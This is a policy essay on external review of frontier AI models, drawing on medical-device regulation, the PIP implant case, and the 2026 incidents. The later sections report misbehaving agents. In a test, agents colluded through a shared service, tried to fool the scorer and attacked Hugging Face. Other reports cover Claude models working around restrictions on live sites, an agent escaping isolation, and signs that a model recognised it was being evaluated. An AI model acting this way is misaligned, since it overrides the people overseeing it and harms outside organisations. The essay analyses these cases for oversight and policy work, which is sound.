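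The 2025 wording required comparing each new model with one that had been through the full assessment, so small gains added up until they reached a limit. The current wording accepts any public risk analysis as the basis for comparison, including the one in the *system card*, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model. Each release can therefore raise the baseline for the next, and a series of modest gains might never count as significant. The regular reports limit this problem because they cover every public model, but outsiders have to review them only in the narrow circumstances described earlier.

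Anthropic has also used a fixed reference. According to its record of policy updates, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Under this commitment, small improvements across several models still require a report once they add up to a clear advance over Opus 4.5.

### How far the likeness to substantial equivalence goes

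| | 510(k) | EU exemption | Anthropic's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the products are alike | FDA | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | Anthropic |
| What the earlier product must have undergone | Possibly no safety review at all | The Code's full assessment, unless it was on the market before July 2025 | A public risk analysis by Anthropic |
| What similarity avoids | A PMA or De Novo request | External testing for that risk | A separate analysis before the next regular report |
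| What happens if the earlier product proves unsafe | The later product usually stays on sale | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped | The policy has no rule for this |

In all three, a comparison with an earlier product replaces some direct examination of the new one. The EU exemption, like the 510(k), also accepts products that were on sale before the rules existed. This matters less for AI than it did for devices, because a new frontier model will outscore anything from before July 2025, so its developer can't use a model that old as the reference. A mesh maker can still trace its product to one from before 1976.

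Under the Code, a new model also loses the exemption if its capabilities exceed the earlier model's by more than a minor amount. FDA, by contrast, can clear a device that does more than its predicate, provided the extra ability doesn't raise different questions of safety.

The Code is looser in other respects. Because it applies risk by risk, a developer could compare a model's cyber skills with one reference model and its biology skills with another. FDA rejects a similar practice by device makers, known as a split predicate. The developer also has to consider only the differences it knows about, and it won't know of any if it hasn't looked. An artificial hip made from the same alloy in the same shape as an earlier one will probably wear much like it, but two models with similar scores can behave differently.

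It is also unclear whether an exempt model can serve as the reference for the next one. A reference must have completed the full assessment, and an exempt model has skipped the external part, so a strict reading rules this out. But a developer could argue that the model completed every step that applied to it. The Commission should settle the question, because that reading would allow long chains of comparison like those in device regulation.

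### Where chains of comparison lead

Zargar and Carr traced the ancestry of the 77 surgical meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 through 2015, and could identify predicates for 74 of them. The typical mesh named one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, because predicates had predicates of their own. The researchers traced 52 of the 74 back to meshes sold before 1976, and the other 22 chains ended at devices with no published predicate. They also examined eleven meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, and found no public clinical data for any of them.

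Twelve of the 74 descended from at least one of three meshes that makers have recalled for flaws in design or materials. Zargar and Carr did not examine whether the twelve shared those flaws, so the study shows how far a flaw could spread through a chain but doesn't measure how often that happened.

The last device in a chain of predicates can also differ greatly from the first, which researchers call *predicate creep*. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, studied the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that FDA cleared in 2009. Its chain of predicates contained 50 devices under 15 FDA product codes, including freezing probes, ultrasonic shears and a surgical sponge. Some of the creep came from gradual change, but the robot also combined functions from several types of simpler tools. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that a company could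 even seek clearance for a "step" device mainly to use it as a predicate for a more ambitious one.

An AI developer could combine products in the same way. A reviewer might find a model safe without tools and a tool for running code safe with a weaker model, but neither finding would show what the new model could do with the tool.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg did not test whether creep had made the robot less safe. They list 24 class II recalls and no class I recalls for it. They also argue that some creep is necessary, since makers who could only copy existing devices could never improve them.

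Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, used software to check whether the differences between devices and their predicates had changed in size. He compared the published descriptions of 2,721 devices cleared in 2020, and of their ancestors, with those of their predicates, and found that the similarity had not changed much since 2003. Similar wording is weak evidence of similar hardware, but the result suggests that FDA has not been allowing larger and larger differences. Even if the differences stay the same size, they still add up over a series of clearances.

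### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose each new version of a model scores 5% higher than the last on a test of some dangerous skill, and a developer may skip external review if the new version scores no more than 20% above a reference version. If the reference is always the previous version, no version ever needs review, even though after ten new versions the score is about 63% above the original (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

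With a fixed reference, the developer compares each version with the last one that reviewers examined.

| Version | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last reviewed version | Result with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | Relies on the original review |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | Relies on the original review |
| 3 | 5% | 16% | Relies on the original review |
| 4 | 5% | 22% | Needs review, then becomes the reference |
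| 5 | 5% | 5% | Relies on the review of version 4 |
| 8 | 5% | 22% | Needs review, then becomes the reference |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | Relies on the review of version 8 |

With the fixed reference, reviewers examine two of ten releases. They review every version that is more than 16% above one they have already examined.

A fixed reference also makes drift easier to detect. Suppose the original model answers 200 of 400 test questions correctly and the next version answers 210. Two models that each had an even chance on every question would differ by at least ten about half the time, so the developer could honestly report that it saw no real difference. If each later version also improved by 5%, the developer might be able to report much the same at every step. But the tenth version after the original would answer about 326 questions correctly, and that gain of 126 over the original would be too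 large to attribute to chance.

A 63% higher score doesn't mean 63% more danger, and a dangerous ability might appear between one version and the next. Comparing versions with a fixed reference detects only gradual change, so each version still has to go through the threshold tests.

### Relying on a product that later fails

Two studies published together in January 2023 examined what happens when a new device relies on a recalled one. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied the 156 devices cleared through 510(k)s that had a class I recall from 2017 through 2021, and could identify predicates for 127 of them. Of those 127, 44% had a predicate with a class I recall of its own, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe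 medical devices* reports that class I recalls were more than six times as common among later devices that descended from recalled products as among those that didn't.

The factor of six probably overstates how much choosing a better predicate would help. A device and its predicate are usually of the same type, and serious recalls are far more common for some types than for others. The two may also share a maker, which might recall both for one fault.

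*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 through 2018, rather than starting from failures. RAPS (2023), a publisher for regulatory professionals, reports that 4,007 of them (about 11%) later had a class I or class II recall. According to MedTech Dive, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to have such a recall, which would raise the chance from about 11% to about 21%.

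Only 6.1% of the recalled devices had cited a recalled predicate, so banning such predicates could have affected at most that share of the recalls. Lefkovich and Rothenberg quote an estimate that 4.3% of all 510(k) devices cite a recalled predicate. Together, these figures imply a recall rate of about 16% for those devices and 11% for the rest, a much smaller difference than Kadakia's team found.

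The shares in the two studies, 44% and 6.1%, differ partly because of timing. Everhart's team looked for recalls that were already under way when FDA cleared the new device, while Kadakia's also counted later recalls. By Fierce Biotech's account, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates in Kadakia's study were recalled before FDA cleared the next device. A ban on using already recalled predicates would miss the other three-quarters. To catch those, a regulator would have to re-examine the later devices whenever a predicate failed. The EU's Code has a rule of this kind for AI, but it allows six months, which is a long time to leave a doubtful model in use.

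Everhart's team found more recalls among devices with newer predicates and among those with several predicates. The University of Minnesota, where some of the team worked, suggests that people may understand newer predicates less well, and that unusual combinations of devices can cause unexpected problems. But McCarty (2023, *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*) reports no discernible link between recalls and technological differences from the predicate. That counts against the idea that creep causes failures, although it covers only the difference between a device and its predicate, not the total difference across a chain of devices. Everhart and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and its associations don't establish causes.

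### The dispute over the 510(k)

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health policy, to study the 510(k). In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee recommended replacing the 510(k), but FDA kept it. The committee reasoned that comparing a new device with an earlier one can establish safety only if someone has established the safety of the earlier one, and nobody had done that for most devices on sale in 1976. It thought no adjustment to the 510(k) could fix this, because the law itself makes equivalence the test. It thought FDA would do better to design a new system that assessed moderate-risk devices directly and followed them after sale. The committee considered clearance poor evidence that a device was safe, but it did not claim that the devices on the market were unsafe.

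Defenders of the 510(k) point out that comparison suits most devices. A company with a new thermometer would learn little from a clinical trial, and doctors have used similar products for decades. Serious recalls of 510(k) devices are also rare, as Dubin's cohort showed. Pinar Karaca-Mandic of Everhart's team, which found problems with some predicates, still credited the route with encouraging innovation and competition, and called for more guidance instead of abolition. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that most academics think comparison with a single predicate gives significant assurance in most cases.

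The committee was right that equivalence doesn't prove safety, but years of use can supply much of the missing evidence, as the defenders argue. This defence is weaker for frontier models, because the reference model will often be only a few months old and lack a long record of safe use. Everhart's finding about newer predicates suggests that comparisons are least reliable when the reference is this new. An AI regulator therefore needs a thorough review of the reference model itself.

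### Agreeing on changes in advance

FDA has another way to handle products that change often. Since December 2022, US law has let a maker include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. Under FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

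The maker of the infection alarm from the earlier example might plan to retrain the software each year on data from more hospitals. The plan could let the maker release the new version only if the alarm still detected at least 90% of infections and raised no more false alarms than before. Extending the alarm to newborn babies would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

To guard against drift, Congress also requires a competitor that uses such a device as its predicate to compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, not with a version the maker later changed under the plan.

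A plan works well for an AI model when the developer can describe the change in advance, such as faster responses or support for another language, but it works badly for new capabilities, which developers often discover only after training. A regulator could instead agree with the developer on limits the model must stay within. For a fixed period, the developer could release any version that scored below a stated limit on an agreed test, with an agreed amount of elicitation. The reviewer would examine the test once instead of examining every model. This arrangement would depend on the quality of the test, so the reviewer should keep some tasks secret and occasionally run them itself.

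### Conditions for relying on an earlier review

A developer should compare each new model with one that had a full external review for the same risk, never with a model that was exempt. The developer should give both models the same tests and tools, because better tools can raise an old model's score as well as a new one's. This means keeping the reference model available after customers have stopped using it. If the new tests show that the reference model was more dangerous than reviewers thought, no model should still rely on its review.

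The review also needs an expiry date, because testers and attackers keep finding better methods. Anthropic abandoned a three-month cycle for its own assessments in 2024 because it led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Six months is a reasonable starting point for the most capable models, and weaker ones could have longer. The Code is wrong to let a similarly safe model skip its six-monthly update, because a model that relies on an old review has more need of a new one.

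When a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, no new model should be allowed to rely on its review from then on. The developer should check models already in use for the same fault within weeks, even if a full review takes longer. Developers also retire old models for commercial reasons, so the regulator has to know why a model was withdrawn. DePuy cited declining demand when it recalled its hip implant in Australia. A public register would help outsiders check which models rely on which reviews. Zargar and Carr could not identify the predicates in 128 cases, mostly because FDA's database had no summary of the device.

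Some changes need a new review even if the model's scores stay the same. Giving a model control of other software changes what it can do, and publishing its weights changes who can use it and whether the developer can withdraw it. Removing a filter that blocks dangerous requests can make existing abilities available to everyone. The new review only needs to cover what the change affects.

Suppose reviewers examined a model's cyber skills in January, under a rule with a 20% limit and a six-month expiry. The developer's later releases might go as follows.

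| Month | Release | Can it rely on an earlier review? |
|---|---|---|
| February | A cheaper model with lower scores | Yes, on January's |
| March | A new version, 16% above the January model | Yes, on January's |
| April | The March version, now able to run code on customers' servers | No, reviewers examine the new access |
| May | A new version, 22% above the January model, with the same access as in April | No, it needs a full review and becomes the new reference |
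| August | A cheaper model that scores the same as the January model, with the same access as in May | Yes, but only on May's, because January's has expired |

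## Choosing the reviewer and the depth of review

EU law put breast implants in its highest risk class from September 2003, and an outside reviewer had been checking the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) since 1997. For more than seven years, PIP filled many of its implants with an unapproved silicone gel. The rules had sent the implants to outside review, but the reviewer didn't find the fault. Whether a reviewer finds a fault depends on who the reviewer is, what it can see, how long it has and what it must check.

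### What PIP's reviewer examined

PIP chose its own notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, as EU law allowed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

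TÜV was required to examine the design file, audit PIP's quality system (including a visit to the factory) and return periodically. It also had the power to arrive unannounced, ask for tests and demand any information it could justify needing. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that it had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

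What a reviewer finds depends heavily on where it has to look. A German appeal court thought TÜV's announced visits were enough because nothing had aroused suspicion. French judges disagreed, and France's highest civil court upheld their finding that TÜV had breached its duties. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, where the evidence was. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, although it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. Staff had deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computer records but had left the approved gel's records intact.

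The French judges reasoned that these figures justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier of the approved gel how much it had delivered. TÜV objected that matching purchases to output was complex, since PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant and might have had gel in stock. That is a reasonable objection to requiring the check at every audit, but a weak one for a year when PIP bought no approved gel.

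The Cour de cassation sent the question of compensation to another court because the lower court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. French inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, who brought the German case, had received her implants in December 2008, four years after the audit that should have revealed the missing purchases.

A closer reading of the design file would not have helped, because the file named the approved gel. The same thing could happen with AI if a developer gave reviewers one version of a model and released another, by mistake or on purpose. A reviewer can guard against this by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights it tests and comparing it with that of the weights the developer later runs. The rule should require a few such checks, since TÜV had the powers it needed and didn't use them.

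### Third-party review of 510(k)s

In the United States, a 1997 law also lets makers of some lower-risk devices send a 510(k) to an accredited private organisation, which reviews it and makes a recommendation to FDA. FDA still makes the final decision.

Maisel (2011) analysed 510(k) recalls for the Institute of Medicine's study of the route, in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*. He found that private third-party organisations had reviewed 9.9% of the recalled 510(k)s and 7.3% of the others. On those figures, the odds of a recall were about 40% higher after a third-party review.

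These are simple percentages, and several things besides the quality of the reviews could explain the difference:

- **Type of device:** Radiology devices made up 17.8% of recalled 510(k)s and 10.1% of the others, and diagnostic tests were also over-represented. If private organisations reviewed more than their share of these, their recall rate would be higher even if their work was as good as FDA's.
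- **Date of clearance:** The programme began partway through the period Maisel studied, so the two groups of devices were on the market for different lengths of time.
- **Cause of the fault:** Manufacturing errors caused 28.8% of the recalls, and neither kind of reviewer could have foreseen most of those from a 510(k) submission.

However, the gap might be wider if the comparison covered only devices that private organisations are allowed to review. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) reports that the law bars them from reviewing devices that are class III, permanently implantable or life-sustaining, and Maisel found that class III and life-sustaining devices were recalled unusually often. To find out whether private reviewers did worse, someone would have to compare privately reviewed devices with FDA-reviewed devices of the same type cleared in the same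 year.

The programme's history is better evidence of problems. Private organisations handled 9.3% of 510(k)s in 2008 but 2.4% in 2020. Miller and colleagues attribute part of the decline to reviews of potentially low quality, which FDA then had to repeat. A manufacturer gains little from a private review that FDA will repeat.

FDA has also had to remove a review firm. In August 2021, after giving notice in March, it withdrew the accreditation of Accelerated Device Approval Services, according to its *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status*. The firm had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. An AI regulator that relies on private reviewers would need the power to remove them and enough staff to repeat some of their reviews.

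### Who selects and who pays

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Can use classified knowledge and doesn't need developers' money | Has few staff and is exposed to political pressure |
| Private evaluator that the developer hires | Can start quickly and may specialise in one danger | Risks losing the next contract after a harsh report |
| Third party with public funding | Doesn't depend on the developer for income | Still needs the developer's cooperation unless the law requires access |

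A conflict of interest arises more from letting developers choose their reviewer than from having them pay for the review. Device makers pay FDA for reviews (Miller and colleagues give a standard fee of $19,870 for a 510(k)), but they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. The breast implant maker PIP, by contrast, could choose its notified body. Developers of AI models could pay into a common fund that covers the reviews, with the regulator assigning each one to an organisation from an approved list.

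In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose some of the same safeguards for private auditing of AI companies. They call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want other ways of paying auditors to be explored urgently. They suggest that several organisations work together where none has all the expertise.

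A regulator that outsources most reviews may lose the ability to recognise a bad one. Miller and colleagues raise this problem for devices and suggest that FDA keep a minimum share of the reviews in each product category. They also propose sending applications to private organisations automatically when FDA's queue gets too long. An AI regulator could do the same when several developers release models in the same month.

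### How much access the reviewer needs

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make it more precise. Each level combines access to the model with information about it, such as its training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results.

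Suppose a developer reports that its model can't write an attack on a certain type of industrial controller. The last column gives invented examples of what a reviewer might find at each level.

| Level | What the reviewer gets | When it may be suitable | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers, and minimal information about it | A minor update or a low-risk model | The model writes the attack when the tester splits the request into harmless-looking parts |
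| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | The usual answer is wrong, but the right one is nearly as probable, so an attacker who tried repeatedly would get it |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | After brief extra training the model writes the attack reliably, so its earlier failures didn't show that it lacked the ability |

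Black-box access can still be fairly deep. A developer can let testers question a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or show them the model's *reasoning traces*, the intermediate text it produces before answering. The evaluator Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an evaluation in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. A reviewer who had seen only the answers would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

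Giving reviewers more access also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, misuse a version without safeguards, or carry one company's know-how to another. They think these risks can probably be controlled with ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and rooms where reviewers can read documents but not remove them. A developer can also let reviewers run advanced tests through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave its computers.

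### How much an audit can establish

A reviewer can have full access to a model and still know little about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and mainly assesses one system. The examples in the last column are again invented.

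| Level | What the audit involves | Is it feasible? | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice | The model's safeguards fail more often than the company reported |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at company-level risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Staff use a stronger, unreleased model without the safeguards that company policy requires |
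| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Not yet | Computing records show a training run missing from the safety documents |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception | Not yet | The company replaces the audited model with another and falsifies the records |

Auditors don't always need the highest level of review to catch fraud. PIP deceived its reviewer for years, but the evidence was in its own purchase records, and a check at roughly the second level would have found it. If PIP had falsified those records too, the auditor would have needed the supplier's figures. The equivalent for an AI company would be comparing its account of a training run with its cloud provider's bills.

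The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. That breadth suits an audit of a whole company, but few auditors could examine all four areas in depth. Most of these areas also have little to do with whether one dangerous capability has crossed a threshold. A regulator that needs a quick answer about cyberattacks should ask for a narrower review and state the review's assurance level.

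### Time, delay and publication

Outside evaluators have often had only days to review a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their scheme, the longest reviews last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong.

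Two results that OpenAI cites show how a hurried review could underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. When the UK institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the results and excluded successes that exploited flaws in the tests.

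The rule must also specify what happens when the reviewer finds a danger. Under the EU law that applied to PIP, a notified body that found a breach had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the product's certificate unless the maker corrected it. A private evaluator of AI usually has no such power, and giving it that power would increase pressure from the developer. It would be safer for the evaluator to report to a regulator that can delay the release and must decide by a deadline, on published grounds.

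Governments can delay a release without such a rule. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the June request about GPT-5.6 was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Two White House offices made the request while officials were still designing their testing framework, so the model had no published standard to meet.

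Reviewers can't publish everything, since a full report on a cyber test might help people carry out attacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a shorter version. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. That is better than the veto Anthropic held over METR's review, even though Anthropic didn't use it. The public version should at least give the reviewer's conclusion, the access and time it had, and what it couldn't test.

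### Current practice in the US and UK

In the US, most government testing is done under agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

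Developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, so the access is deep in one respect. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. The agreements are meant to support "voluntary product improvements", and the announcement contains no reference to a power to stop a release. The separate 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary.

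According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 and has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. In one test of GPT-5.5, the institute's experts found a single way past the safeguards that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. But the institute can't compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help write technical standards but says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

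In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reportedly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first. Less than three weeks later the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House did not immediately comment on either report.

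The American request had a plausible security reason, since a model that finds software flaws could expose government systems before anyone has fixed the flaws. But if the two governments reviewed in sequence and each took 30 days, the second would finish after 60, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip the second review. The two could test at the same time and share urgent findings if both had secure facilities. A legal right of access would help the British institute with a reluctant developer in the UK, but it might not settle a dispute with the US government over an unreleased American model.

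OpenAI's playbook, published in May, is mainly about how outsiders should test models. OpenAI asks them to state whether they are measuring a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards, since each needs a different set-up. It also asks them to check for problems that distort scores, such as refusals, answers the model saw in training, and faulty questions. OpenAI shares advice on getting the most out of its models, and has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5.

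This is good advice, and a developer often knows best how to make its model perform well. The playbook also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, the developer's own coding tool. This minimum is harmless as long as reviewers can go beyond it and choose their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The playbook does not specify who selects and pays the evaluators, or whether they can delay a release.

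Illinois will go further by requiring the largest developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. A yearly audit suits company-wide matters, such as security and whether staff follow the safety policy. It is a poor substitute for reviewing a new model, because a developer may release several models between audits. Illinois also lets each developer set its own capability thresholds, so an auditor who checked only whether the company had kept to them could approve a company whose thresholds were too high.

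### When to leave the review inside the company

Deeper external reviews cost more. The decision rule given earlier counted reviewers' work and delay, and it should also count the risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deep review costs $20 million and carries a 1% chance of a leak that would do $1 billion of harm. That risk adds $10 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $30 million. The review is still clearly worthwhile if it prevents $200 million of harm, as in the pathogen example, but not if it prevents $25 million. In the second case, the regulator could choose a shallower review with less risk of a leak, or leave the work to the developer.

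Qualified reviewers are also scarce. FDA has long struggled to hire technical staff, partly because of living costs around Washington, according to Miller and colleagues. The UK institute has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, which suggests the shortage can be eased. Developers' own staff also have to set up and supervise reviewers' access, according to Charnock and colleagues.

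These are good reasons to let the developer evaluate minor capabilities itself and to vary the depth of the other reviews. They are weaker reasons to let it evaluate severe dangers itself, because a government can train reviewers and build secure facilities. The regulator should still be able to spot-check internal evaluations, and the developer shouldn't know in advance which ones it will pick.

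The arrangements in this table are suggestions, and a regulator would need to adjust them as it learned what reviewers find.

| Subject of the review | Reviewer | Access | Time | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update covered by an earlier review | The developer, with spot checks | AL1 for the spot checks | A few days | A short summary |
| Offensive cyber ability | An evaluator the regulator assigns | AL2, with safeguards removed for some tests | Two weeks, or longer if scores are still rising | Methods and results, without usable attacks |
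| Help with biological weapons | A government institute | AL3, in a secure facility | More than 20 working days | The conclusion, and the access and time allowed |
| Automation of AI research | A publicly funded third party | AL2, plus internal records and interviews with staff | Several weeks | The conclusion, with reasons redacted only where necessary |

When reviewing whether a model can automate AI research, the records and interviews matter more than deeper access to the model. A reviewer outside the company can measure how well a model writes code, but needs internal records to find out how much of the company's research the model already does.

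## Timing the review and correcting a wrong classification

An artificial hip can't hurt a patient until a surgeon implants it. Under US law, a maker that wants to test a significant-risk device on patients before selling it needs permission from both FDA and an ethics committee. AI laws mostly lack such a requirement, although a model can do harm as soon as its developer gives it tools and a network connection. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside organisations while their developers were still testing them.

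### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own using software tools) had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did, largely from about 1,300 transcripts.

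Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to exploit didn't offer a way in. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal service and found a way to leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They soon worked out how to calculate the right answers, but wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked.

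A review before public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

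The shared software service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security response the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Despite this warning, the ExploitGym runs began two days later. A rule against starting dangerous tests until the company had explained the failure would probably have delayed the runs.

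### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

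In another group of cases, the test was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models lacked the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on released products, which is normal in a test of what a model can do. One outside partner had built all the evaluations.

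These cases complicate the argument for earlier external review. Testing a model without its safeguards creates some of the danger that the review is meant to prevent, so outside reviewers need to isolate the model as securely as the developer does.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

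| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend), automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, filters and investigations after the event |

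OpenAI treats moving a model out of isolation as a large change in risk. Before the move, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work.

Isolation can still fail, as it did on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a fault in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its monitoring now stops a job automatically when a model reaches the internet. The automatic stop may matter more, because the central control doesn't help until someone decides to use it.

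Most of this is internal evaluation. A group of OpenAI's leaders may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The scheme includes outside testing only for the most capable models, and only before public release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate pilot, announced two days earlier, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot could let outsiders find problems well before release, but because it is voluntary, they have no lasting right to that access.

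### Review before internal use

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that critics have called internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. The federal framework reportedly limits employees' access, but this would do little if developers submit models close to release, because staff may already have used them for months. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need the state's approval for that use.

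Some of the proposals for earlier checks come from OpenAI. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI's Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so this is advocacy, but he also calls for mandatory national rules that would bind OpenAI.

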